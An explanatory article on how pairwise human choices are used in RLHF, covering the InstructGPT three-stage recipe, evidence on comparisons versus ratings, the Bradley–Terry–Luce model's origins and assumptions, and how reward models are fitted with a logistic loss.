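# Learning from pairwise choices in instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback

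## What are pairwise choices for in training a language model to follow instructions?

A pairwise choice records which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. Developers collect large numbers of these choices to train the language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use the choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the steps that turn a general text predictor into a system that answers questions and carries out requests.

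### From predicting text to following instructions

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its parameters so that it gives a high probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. To generate text, the model draws a next token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The result is a plausible continuation of the prompt, but not necessarily an answer to it.

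*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling act and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training of the kind described below, replies with two sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

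Both models produced the right name, so a missing fact does not explain the difference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, attributes the problem to the training objective. Predicting the next token of a web page, where a question may well be followed by nine more questions, is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making the model larger does not in itself make it better at following instructions.

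The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to sample prompts, and developers continue training the pretrained model on these demonstrations with the same next-token objective. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, developers usually compute the loss only on the response tokens, so that the model learns to answer prompts, not to write them. Between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples can be enough for a narrow purpose. General-purpose models are now trained on around a million, with most of the responses written by other language models.

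A demonstration shows one acceptable response, but not how it compares with others the model might have given or which departures from it would matter. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the objective used to train a model on demonstrations does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. It also rewards the model for imitating every demonstration, including careless ones. In one of the paper's examples, which use Reddit posts, a young man asks for tips before a first date at the beach. One model's summary mentions the date, the beach and his questions about what to bring and do. Another model's summary adds that this is his first ever date, that they are cycling there and that he is nervous. Either summary would pass as a demonstration, so developers need a judgement between the two to know which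 to encourage.

Pairwise choices can also cover tasks that people would struggle to demonstrate, because telling a good answer from a bad one is usually far easier than writing a good one.

### The three stages

Ouyang and colleagues set out what became the standard recipe. Developers first train the language model on demonstrations, then fit a reward model to people's choices, and finally use reinforcement learning to train the language model against that reward model. A prompt from Lambert's lecture, "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence", can illustrate these steps.

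In the first stage, annotators write demonstrations for many prompts, and developers fine-tune the pretrained model on them. The model now replies to the sky prompt with a sentence about the sky, which can vary because the model samples its tokens at random. Suppose it produces two responses, both in the right form. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Response B says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff" and that it is basically physics.

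In the second stage, an annotator reads the two responses and picks A. Developers gather many thousands of such choices, over many prompts, and fit a reward model to them. This second model, usually built from the first, takes a prompt and one response and returns a number. Fitting pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the other. Afterward, A might score 1.3 and B −0.4 (invented figures). Only the reward gap of 1.7 is meaningful, because choices between responses carry no information about an absolute level. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model, the gap equals the log odds that an annotator prefers A to B.

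In the third stage, the language model generates new responses to the sky prompt and thousands of others, and the reward model scores them in place of the annotators. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses like A more probable and low-scoring ones like B less probable. A penalty discourages large departures from the model that the first stage produced. Developers can then collect new choices between the improved model's responses and repeat the second and third stages. Other methods train the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model.

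Some notation makes this shorter to state. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for a response. The reward model's score is $r(x, y)$. The language model, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability, is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Leaving the penalty aside, the third stage looks for the policy with the highest average reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big],$$

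where $D$ is the collection of prompts: draw a prompt, let the policy respond, score the response, and average over many draws.

"Instruction tuning" has a narrow and a wide sense, which has caused confusion. Lambert uses the narrow sense, supervised fine-tuning alone, and treats training on preferences as a separate step. For current models he lists a further step, reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. The wide sense covers everything that makes a pretrained model follow instructions, including training on preferences. Lambert recalls a popular claim from 2023 that instruction tuning is enough for alignment. In the narrow sense, this means that supervised fine-tuning is enough without training on preferences, which he considers refuted. The wide sense already includes training on preferences, so under that reading we can learn almost nothing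 from the claim about whether preferences are needed.

### History

Learning from pairwise choices was used in simulated robotics and video games before it was applied to language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built on earlier work on learning from ratings and rankings. They wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, so they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices, made in under an hour. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to summarising text and continuing it in a given style. Stiennon and colleagues later improved summaries of online posts until people preferred them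 to the summaries the posts' authors had written. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to following instructions in general, and OpenAI used nearly the same procedure for ChatGPT later that year.

### Why comparisons and not marks out of ten

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, but the usual objection to asking annotators for one is that people do not use scales consistently. Two annotators may give the same response a seven and a five, and a single annotator's standard can shift during the day. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Ziegler and colleagues report the same difficulty in their early experiments, and they found comparisons almost as useful as numbers in tests on artificial tasks.

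These remarks come from working experience, not from measurements of the annotators. Christiano and colleagues did measure how using comparisons instead of scores affected learning, with a simulated annotator that had access to the true reward. On the robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

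Research on crowdsourcing has measured people's judgments directly. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person either to give every item a number or to pick the item with the larger value from each pair. They then converted the numbers into orderings and counted errors in both groups.

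| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
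| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and less error-prone in all seven tasks, though the margins varied widely. Some of the time saved may be because participants who compared gave one answer per pair, while the other group gave two. The tasks closest to judging a chatbot's response were those with taglines and search results, where comparing reduced error by only two and five percentage points. Those tasks have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between participants.

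*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that collecting scores and converting them into an ordering loses nothing only if scores and comparisons have the same random error, which they do not. But a comparison carries less information than a score, because it gives a single bit where a score can take many values. Shah and colleagues worked out how these two effects trade off. With $n$ judgements spread evenly over $d$ items, the expected squared error per item is $d\sigma^2/n$ for scores, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error in one score. For comparisons, the error falls with $n$ at the same rate, but it depends on a different noise level and on how far apart the items are. Comparisons are therefore more accurate exactly when their noise is low enough to make up for the lost detail.

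Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked annotators to judge how positive or negative phrases were. For the same number of annotations, picking the most positive and most negative phrases from a small set gave significantly more reliable results than using a rating scale, especially when there were few annotations.

Whole responses are harder to judge than phrases. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings from one to seven and, independently, choices between the same responses. The two methods disagreed in 59% of 500 human comparisons. In most of these disagreements, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. Outright reversals made up 14% of the total. The evaluation method also affected which trained model looked better. When annotators compared responses, the model trained on choices gained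 11.2 points over its starting point and the model trained on ratings gained 5.3. When annotators rated responses, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively.

Comparisons also don't guarantee that people will agree. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators closely, and the annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that annotators comparing long factual answers, code or mathematics can easily miss one false statement and go by the writing style.

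There is little evidence on whether ratings or pairwise choices make the better reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from Nvidia, noted that public datasets did not allow a fair comparison, and added choices to a dataset that already had ratings. A reward model that combined the two then led RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a survey of 95 papers, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) say it is unclear how best to collect feedback on subjective matters.

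Whitfill and Slocum (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, while another only polishes the wording of two other answers. The second model leads by two wins to one. They prove that no training method that uses only which response won can always find the model its developer would most prefer, because such data do not show how much an improvement on one prompt is worth compared with an improvement on another. They asked five annotators how much they would pay for each improvement, which the annotators reported took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. The amounts were hypothetical, and the comparison somewhat favours the model trained on them because both models were tested on predicting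 amounts.

As a compromise, many developers ask whether one response is slightly or much better than another. Lambert notes that they have often kept only which response was better. However, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a way to fit reward models to the graded answers.

On balance, comparing responses is quicker and somewhat less noisy than scoring them, and common practice is to train on comparisons. But an annotator who picks A over B doesn't provide the score $r(x, A)$, which the third stage needs. Training a reward model to supply these scores relies on the assumption that each response has a score and that people's choices reveal it. People's choices may not fit any set of scores. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences, because scoring A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The central question about the method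 is therefore what must be true of human choices for one score per response to represent them.

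## How does the Bradley–Terry–Luce model turn choices into scores?

The Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model gives each option a positive number, its strength. When a person compares two options, the probability of choosing one of them is its share of their combined strength. For options $i$ and $j$ with strengths $p_i$ and $p_j$,

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j},$$

where $i \succ j$ means that the person prefers $i$ to $j$. An option with strength 6 beats an option with strength 2 in six comparisons out of eight. The odds in its favour, meaning the probability of a win divided by the probability of a loss, are $p_i/p_j$, or 3 to 1.

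Reward models work with the logarithm of strength, $r_i = \ln p_i$, which can be positive or negative. Substituting $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The two formulas are the same model, written once with ratios of strengths and once with differences of scores. At a reward gap of 0, the choice is even. At a gap of 1, the higher-scoring option wins 73% of the time, at 2 it wins 88%, and at 3 it wins 95%. For the two responses about the blue sky, the gap of 1.7 means an annotator should pick the better one about 85% of the time.

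We get scores from choices by running the formula in reverse. Suppose annotators prefer response A to B three times in four, and B to C two times in three. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so A is three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C. A must be six times as strong as C, so annotators should prefer it six times in seven, or about 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 reproduce all three preference rates, and the scores are their natural logarithms, $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and 0.

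The gap between two options' scores depends entirely on how often people choose the weaker one. If every annotator preferred A to B every time, the odds would be infinite and no finite gap would match them, whether A was vastly better or only slightly, but obviously, better.

### Where the model came from

The idea of measuring a difference by people's inconsistency comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) set out to measure qualities with no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting samples or children's drawings. He noted that an observer who compares the same two samples more than once does not always give the same answer. He supposed that each sample makes an impression that varies around a typical value, and that the observer picks the sample that makes the stronger impression at that moment. He spaced his scale so that the impressions of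 each sample followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). The share of comparisons that a sample wins then gives the distance between the two typical values.

Thurstone described five cases of his law, each simpler than the last. Case V assumes that the impressions of all samples vary equally and independently. He thought this assumption acceptable for rough measurement but warned against making it without an experimental test.

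The formula with strengths came from chess. In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, Ernst Zermelo (1929) wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs meet more often than others, so that a simple count of wins can mislead. He used maximum likelihood, which finds the strengths that make the actual results most probable, and tried it on the New York tournament of 1924. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, observes that Zermelo asserted the formula without arguing for it. Researchers who arrived at the same model in the 1950s did not cite him and may not have known of his paper. According to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, Zermelo also missed the useful step of taking logarithms, which puts strengths on a linear scale. Today's Elo ratings in chess descend from the same model.

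The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model again in 1952. They worked on food tasting. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) explains that people judge samples more easily when they have only a few at a time and their senses do not tire. Bradley and Terry added statistical tests, including tests of whether the samples differ at all and whether groups of tasters agree. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce justified the model by deriving its formula from a single assumption about how people choose from sets of any size.

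### Deriving the formula from noisy judgement

Thurstone's fluctuating impressions also lead to the BTL formula if the fluctuations have a different shape. Let $u_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$ be the value that an annotator sees in option $i$ when choosing, where $r_i$ is the option's score and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. Suppose that the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that such a noise term is at most $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. With $p_i = e^{r_i}$ as before, this gives

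$$P(u_i \le t) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-(t - r_i)}\big) = \exp\!\big(-p_i e^{-t}\big).$$

Option $i$ wins if $u_i$ takes some value $t$ and $u_j$ falls below it. To find the total probability, we multiply the density of $u_i$ at $t$ by the probability that $u_j$ is below $t$, and integrate over all values of $t$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} p_i e^{-t} \exp\!\big(-p_i e^{-t}\big) \exp\!\big(-p_j e^{-t}\big)\, dt = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} (p_i + p_j)\, e^{-t} \exp\!\big(-(p_i + p_j) e^{-t}\big)\, dt.$$

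The last integrand is itself a Gumbel density, so the integral equals 1 and only $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$ remains.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts a 1967 argument for why the noise might follow a Gumbel distribution. The argument assumes that an impression results from many small stimuli. If the impression is their average, it follows a normal distribution, as Thurstone assumed. If it is the strongest of them, it usually follows a Gumbel distribution. Neither assumption obviously describes how a person reads two answers to a question. The paper also shows that several other kinds of noise, including exponentially distributed impressions with mean $p_i$, produce exactly the same formula, so a good fit to people's choices is not evidence for Gumbel noise in particular.

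With normal noise, the probability of preferring $i$ is $\Phi\big((r_i - r_j)/(\sqrt{2}\,s)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $s$ is the standard deviation of each impression. In practice, the result differs little from that of the BTL model. In the example with responses A, B and C, winning three times in four corresponds to 0.674 standard deviations on the normal curve, and winning two times in three corresponds to 0.431. These add up to 1.105, so A should beat C 86.5% of the time. The BTL model gives 85.7%, and it would take many thousands of comparisons to tell the two apart.

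The models' predictions differ more when one item is much stronger than the other. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, C should beat A about once in 360 comparisons under the BTL model and about once in 2,000 under Thurstone's. However, Bradley found that the two models give very similar results in applications, and *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites later work that found the same. Bradley preferred the logistic form because statisticians had developed more extensions of it.

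### What the model assumes about annotators

Early work on RLHF used the formula without explaining what it assumes about people judging text. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) reconstruct the assumptions in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. In their account, every response to a given prompt has one fixed utility, $r(x, y)$. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response, then picks the response with the higher total. The only randomness comes from which annotator is selected. For every prompt and every pair of responses, the difference between an annotator's two biases follows the same standard logistic distribution. Independent Gumbel biases of equal spread have this property.

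On this reading, a gap of 1.7 means that about 85% of annotators would prefer the higher-scoring response, not that any single annotator's choice would vary if they repeated the comparison. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the same formula follows if the randomness lies in each comparison instead. Pairwise choices alone do not show which explanation is right, since most annotators see a given pair only once.

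Thurstone noted that moving from one observer to many requires an extra assumption. He thought it safe to treat a group's impressions as normally distributed unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". If half of the annotators like bullet points and the other half dislike them, their biases form two clusters that a single normal distribution doesn't describe.

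In an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two tasters each made 15 comparisons of roast pork from hogs raised on three diets. Pork from the first diet won one of its ten comparisons with one taster and seven of ten with the other. Pooling the data gave strengths of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33 for the three diets, with no significant difference between them. A separate test showed that the tasters disagreed, so the pooled strengths describe neither person's taste well, although they summarize the 30 choices fairly.

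### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's derivation needs neither noise nor utilities. His choice axiom holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Formally, if $P_T(i)$ is the probability of choosing $i$ from a full set $T$, then the probability of choosing it from a smaller set $S$ is

$$P_S(i) = \frac{P_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} P_T(k)}.$$

When some options disappear, the probabilities of the others grow in proportion. If we take $P_T(i)$ as the strength $p_i$, the formula becomes $p_i / \sum_{k \in S} p_k$, which is the BTL model when $S$ has two options. If responses A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, people choosing among all three pick A 67% of the time, B 22% and C 11%. Without C, they pick A 75% of the time and B 25%, so they still pick A three times as often as B.

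Hamilton and colleagues report that Luce proposed the axiom for simple decisions and did not expect it to hold everywhere. He recognised that when people make a complex choice in stages, the categories they use along the way can affect the result.

The best-known counterexample involves near-duplicates. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to travel by car or by red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally attractive, so the axiom implies that each option gets a third of the trips. But a commuter who doesn't care about colour will still take the car half the time and split the other half between the buses. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* describes a fix in which the person first chooses an attribute, such as "car" or "bus", and then chooses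 among the options that have it, using a Luce-type formula at both steps. This reduces to Luce's rule when no two options share an attribute.

Near-duplicates also cause trouble when annotators see only two responses at a time, rather than three as in this example. If A′ is a copy of response A with one typing error corrected, annotators might prefer A′ to A 95% of the time, because the correction is the only difference. They might also be evenly split between A and a quite different response B. The BTL model then implies that they prefer A′ to B 95% of the time, although correcting one typing error would hardly settle a choice between two different answers.

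The assumption that fails here is independent noise. Whatever an annotator happens to like or dislike about A applies equally to A′, so it cancels when the two are side by side. Thurstone's full law allows for this with a correlation between the two impressions:

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12} \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2 \rho\, \sigma_1 \sigma_2}.$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the typical values of the two samples, $x_{12}$ is the distance on the normal curve that matches the share of choices, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads of the impressions, and $\rho$ is their correlation. When $\rho$ is close to 1, a one-sided vote can come from a tiny difference in value. Thurstone could not estimate a separate correlation for each pair because there would always be more unknowns than equations. He set the correlation to zero in his simpler cases, and the BTL model has no correlation term.

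### From pairs to full rankings

Annotators sometimes put several responses in order. The usual extension of the BTL model to rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, named after Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: a person picks the best option from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on, following Luce's rule each time. For three responses,

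$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B + p_C} \times \frac{p_B}{p_B + p_C}.$$

With strengths of 6, 2 and 1, this probability is $\tfrac{6}{9} \times \tfrac{2}{3}$, or 44%. The reverse order has a probability of $\tfrac{1}{9} \times \tfrac{2}{8}$, or about 3%. Summed over all six orders, the probability that A ranks above B is $\tfrac{3}{4}$, the same as in the pairwise model. The Gumbel account also extends to rankings. If an annotator forms one noisy value for each response and sorts the responses by these values, the orders follow the Plackett–Luce model.

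### What choices leave open

Since only the gaps between scores matter, we can add the same constant to every score, and statisticians choose that constant by convention. Zermelo made the strengths add up to a fixed total, and statisticians now commonly make the scores add up to zero.

Preference data leave a separate additive constant undetermined for each prompt, because annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt. If $r(x, y)$ fits the choices, then $r(x, y) + c(x)$ fits them equally well for any function $c$ of the prompt. Scores of 1.3 for an explanation of the sky and 0.2 for a poem therefore do not mean that the explanation is better. Zermelo had the same problem with tournaments in which two groups of players never played each other. Comparing responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues recommend for another reason, would fix the constants relative to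 one another.

For reinforcement learning the free constants are harmless in principle. The average reward of a policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y) + c(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[c(x)\big],$$

and the last term is the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change.

The scale of the scores depends on the assumed size of the noise, because doubling both the scores and the noise doesn't change any choice probability. The BTL model sets the scale by giving the noise a standard size. Chess ratings use a different scale, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A reward gap of 1 would be about 174 points on that scale.

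Sun and colleagues describe the same ambiguity using a parameter, $\beta$, for an annotator's ability. They write the probability of a correct choice as $\sigma(\beta \Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in utility. Only the product $\beta \Delta r$ affects what annotators choose. If the utilities of responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, annotators label about 67% of pairs correctly when $\beta s = 1$ and about 78% when $\beta s = 2$. The choices would look the same whether the improvement came from more careful annotators or more varied responses.

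Using a single unit for all prompts also assumes that they are equally easy to judge. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that reward modelling usually assumes the same noise level everywhere, although some questions are much harder to evaluate. He compares this to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. Suppose two prompts each have a pair of responses with a true gap of 1, but the noise is half the standard size on the first prompt and twice the standard size on the second. Annotators will choose the better response 88% of the time on the first and 62% on the second. A model that assumes standard noise will estimate the gaps as 2 and 0.5. The fitted gap therefore depends on both how much better a response is and how easily people can see that it is better.

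To pick the best of several responses to one prompt, a developer only needs scores that put them in the right order, as Sun and colleagues stress. Training that weighs a gain on one prompt against a loss on another, or against a penalty, also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

### The triangle condition

Since the log odds between two options equal the difference between their scores, going around any three options brings us back to where we started:

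$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} + \ln\frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)} + \ln\frac{P(C \succ A)}{P(A \succ C)} = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

In the earlier example the sum is $\ln 3 + \ln 2 - \ln 6 = 0$. Put another way, the condition is that a cycle is equally likely in either direction. If the three comparisons are independent, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is $\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{7}$, or one in 14. The chance of the three opposite results is $\tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{6}{7}$, which is also one in 14.

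The condition is sufficient as well as necessary, as long as no choice is completely certain. If it holds for every three options, we can give one option a score of 0 and each of the others a score equal to its log odds against that option. The condition then guarantees that the difference between any two of the other scores equals the log odds between those two options. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, call this condition the product rule and explain that it plays the same role for pairs as the choice axiom does for choices from sets of every size.

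The Bradley–Terry–Luce model assumes much more than transitivity. Suppose annotators prefer A to B three times in four and B to C two times in three, but prefer A to C only 60% of the time. The majorities still rank the responses consistently, with A first and C last. But under the model, the odds of A over C should be the product of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, which is 6 to 1, and here they are only 1.5 to 1. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no set of scores can reproduce the true probabilities.

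The more options there are, the more ways the model can fail to fit the choice probabilities. Among $n$ options there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each with its own probability, but only $n - 1$ score gaps can be adjusted independently. Four options have six probabilities and three free gaps, while ten options have 45 probabilities and nine free gaps.

Bradley illustrates how to test the condition with 372 comparisons from a taste test of four versions of a product. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 3 by 46 to 17, and version 3 to version 1 by 39 to 15. Multiplying the odds suggests that version 2 should beat version 1 by about 7 to 1, but the actual count was 112 to 28, or 4 to 1. The numbers are small enough that chance could account for much of the difference, and Bradley's test on the full data gave no reason to doubt the model. In his experience with food and consumer products, the model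 usually fitted well. Where it did not, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked. Responses to a prompt can differ in many characteristics at once, so his results with food do not show whether people's judgements of text meet the condition.

The fitted scores do not show whether the choices violate the model's assumptions. Hamilton and colleagues show that, for a given set of pairings, the scores depend only on how many comparisons each option won in total. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results would leave every total, and therefore every score, unchanged. When annotators' choices form a cycle like this with equal strength, the model gives the three responses equal scores and predicts an even choice between any two. A developer can discover the cycle only by comparing the predicted choices with the actual ones for each pair.

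## How is a reward model fitted to people's choices?

A statistician can estimate a separate score for each of four food products because tasters compare the same four repeatedly. With text, annotators usually see a given pair of responses only once, and the language model will produce new responses that nobody has compared. Developers therefore fit a reward model that computes a score from a response's text.

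### Turning a language model into a reward model

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, usually one that has already had supervised fine-tuning. At each token, a language model condenses the text up to that point into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the hidden state. Its output layer turns the hidden state into one value for every token in the vocabulary, and these values determine the probabilities of the next token. Developers remove this output layer and attach one that returns a single number:

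$$r_\theta(x, y) = w \cdot h_\theta(x, y).$$

Here $h_\theta(x, y)$ is the hidden state at the last token of the response, and $w$ is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable parameters of the network, including $w$. The score comes from the last token because the network has processed the whole response only at that point.

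To learn from a choice, the network scores the two responses separately. Let $y^+$ be the response that the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the other one. Under the BTL model, the probability of the observed choice is $\sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y^+) - r_\theta(x, y^-)\big)$. Like Zermelo with his chess players, developers look for the parameters that make all the observed choices together as probable as possible. The probability of many independent choices is a product, and taking the logarithm turns it into a sum. Reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise, the loss:

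$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big( r_\theta(x_n, y_n^+) - r_\theta(x_n, y_n^-) \big),$$

where $N$ is the number of choices. As Lambert notes, some papers write each term as $\log(1 + e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. The two forms are equal.

Suppose the network currently gives the preferred response a score of 1.2 and the other a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) = 0.69$. The loss for this pair is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. To reduce it, training follows the gradient, which describes how the loss changes with each parameter:

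$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x, y^+) - \nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x, y^-)\big).$$

The first factor is the weight of the pair, here $1 - 0.69 = 0.31$. A gradient descent step raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, both in proportion to this weight. If we could adjust the two scores directly, a step of size 1 would move them to 1.51 and 0.09, and the predicted probability would rise to 0.81. Real steps are much smaller and change parameters that the network uses for every response.

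The weight depends on how surprising the choice was:

| Gap (preferred minus other) | Predicted probability | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

A pair hardly affects the network if the network already predicts the annotator's choice with confidence, but it has almost full weight if the network confidently predicts the opposite choice. An annotator who clicks the wrong button on an easy pair therefore influences the network more than one who chooses correctly.

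When annotators disagree about a pair, these pushes cancel once the predicted probability matches the share who chose each response. If 75 of 100 people prefer A, this happens at a predicted probability of 0.75 for A, where 75 pushes of 0.25 in one direction cancel 25 pushes of 0.75 in the other. Under the BTL model, the gap is then $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. But most pairs have only one label, so no opposing label on the same pair limits the gap. A large network could memorise each pair and keep widening the gap, with the loss falling towards zero. Only similar pairs with opposite labels prevent this, and only as long as the network responds to what the pairs have in common.

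For this reason, developers usually go through the data only once. But when Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models under varied settings in *RewardBench 2*, eight of their 18 best models were trained on the data twice.

### Logistic regression on differences

Apart from the network, this is a standard statistical method. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by applying $\sigma$ to a weighted sum of input features. If we freeze everything in the reward model except the last layer, the predicted probability is

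$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big( w \cdot (h^+ - h^-) \big),$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the hidden states for the two responses. The input features are the differences between the hidden states, and $w$ contains the regression weights. There is no intercept, because a constant added to both scores cancels.

The classical BTL model is the special case in which each option has its own feature, equal to 1 for that option and 0 for all others, so each weight is that option's score. A reward model instead uses features of the text, and full training adjusts both the features and the weights.

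Any feature that depends only on the prompt is the same in $h^+$ and $h^-$, so it cancels in the difference. This is why adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues started from the language model GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They used a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful text.

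Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models in OpenAI's web interface. The contractors wrote the others, including the first batch, because users of the original GPT-3 rarely phrased their requests as instructions. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and put no customer in both the training and test data. Over 96% of the text was in English. Almost half of the reward-model prompts asked for a piece of writing, while 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas.

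Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, each with a demonstration, and the reward model used 33,000. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors had to infer what the user wanted and skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

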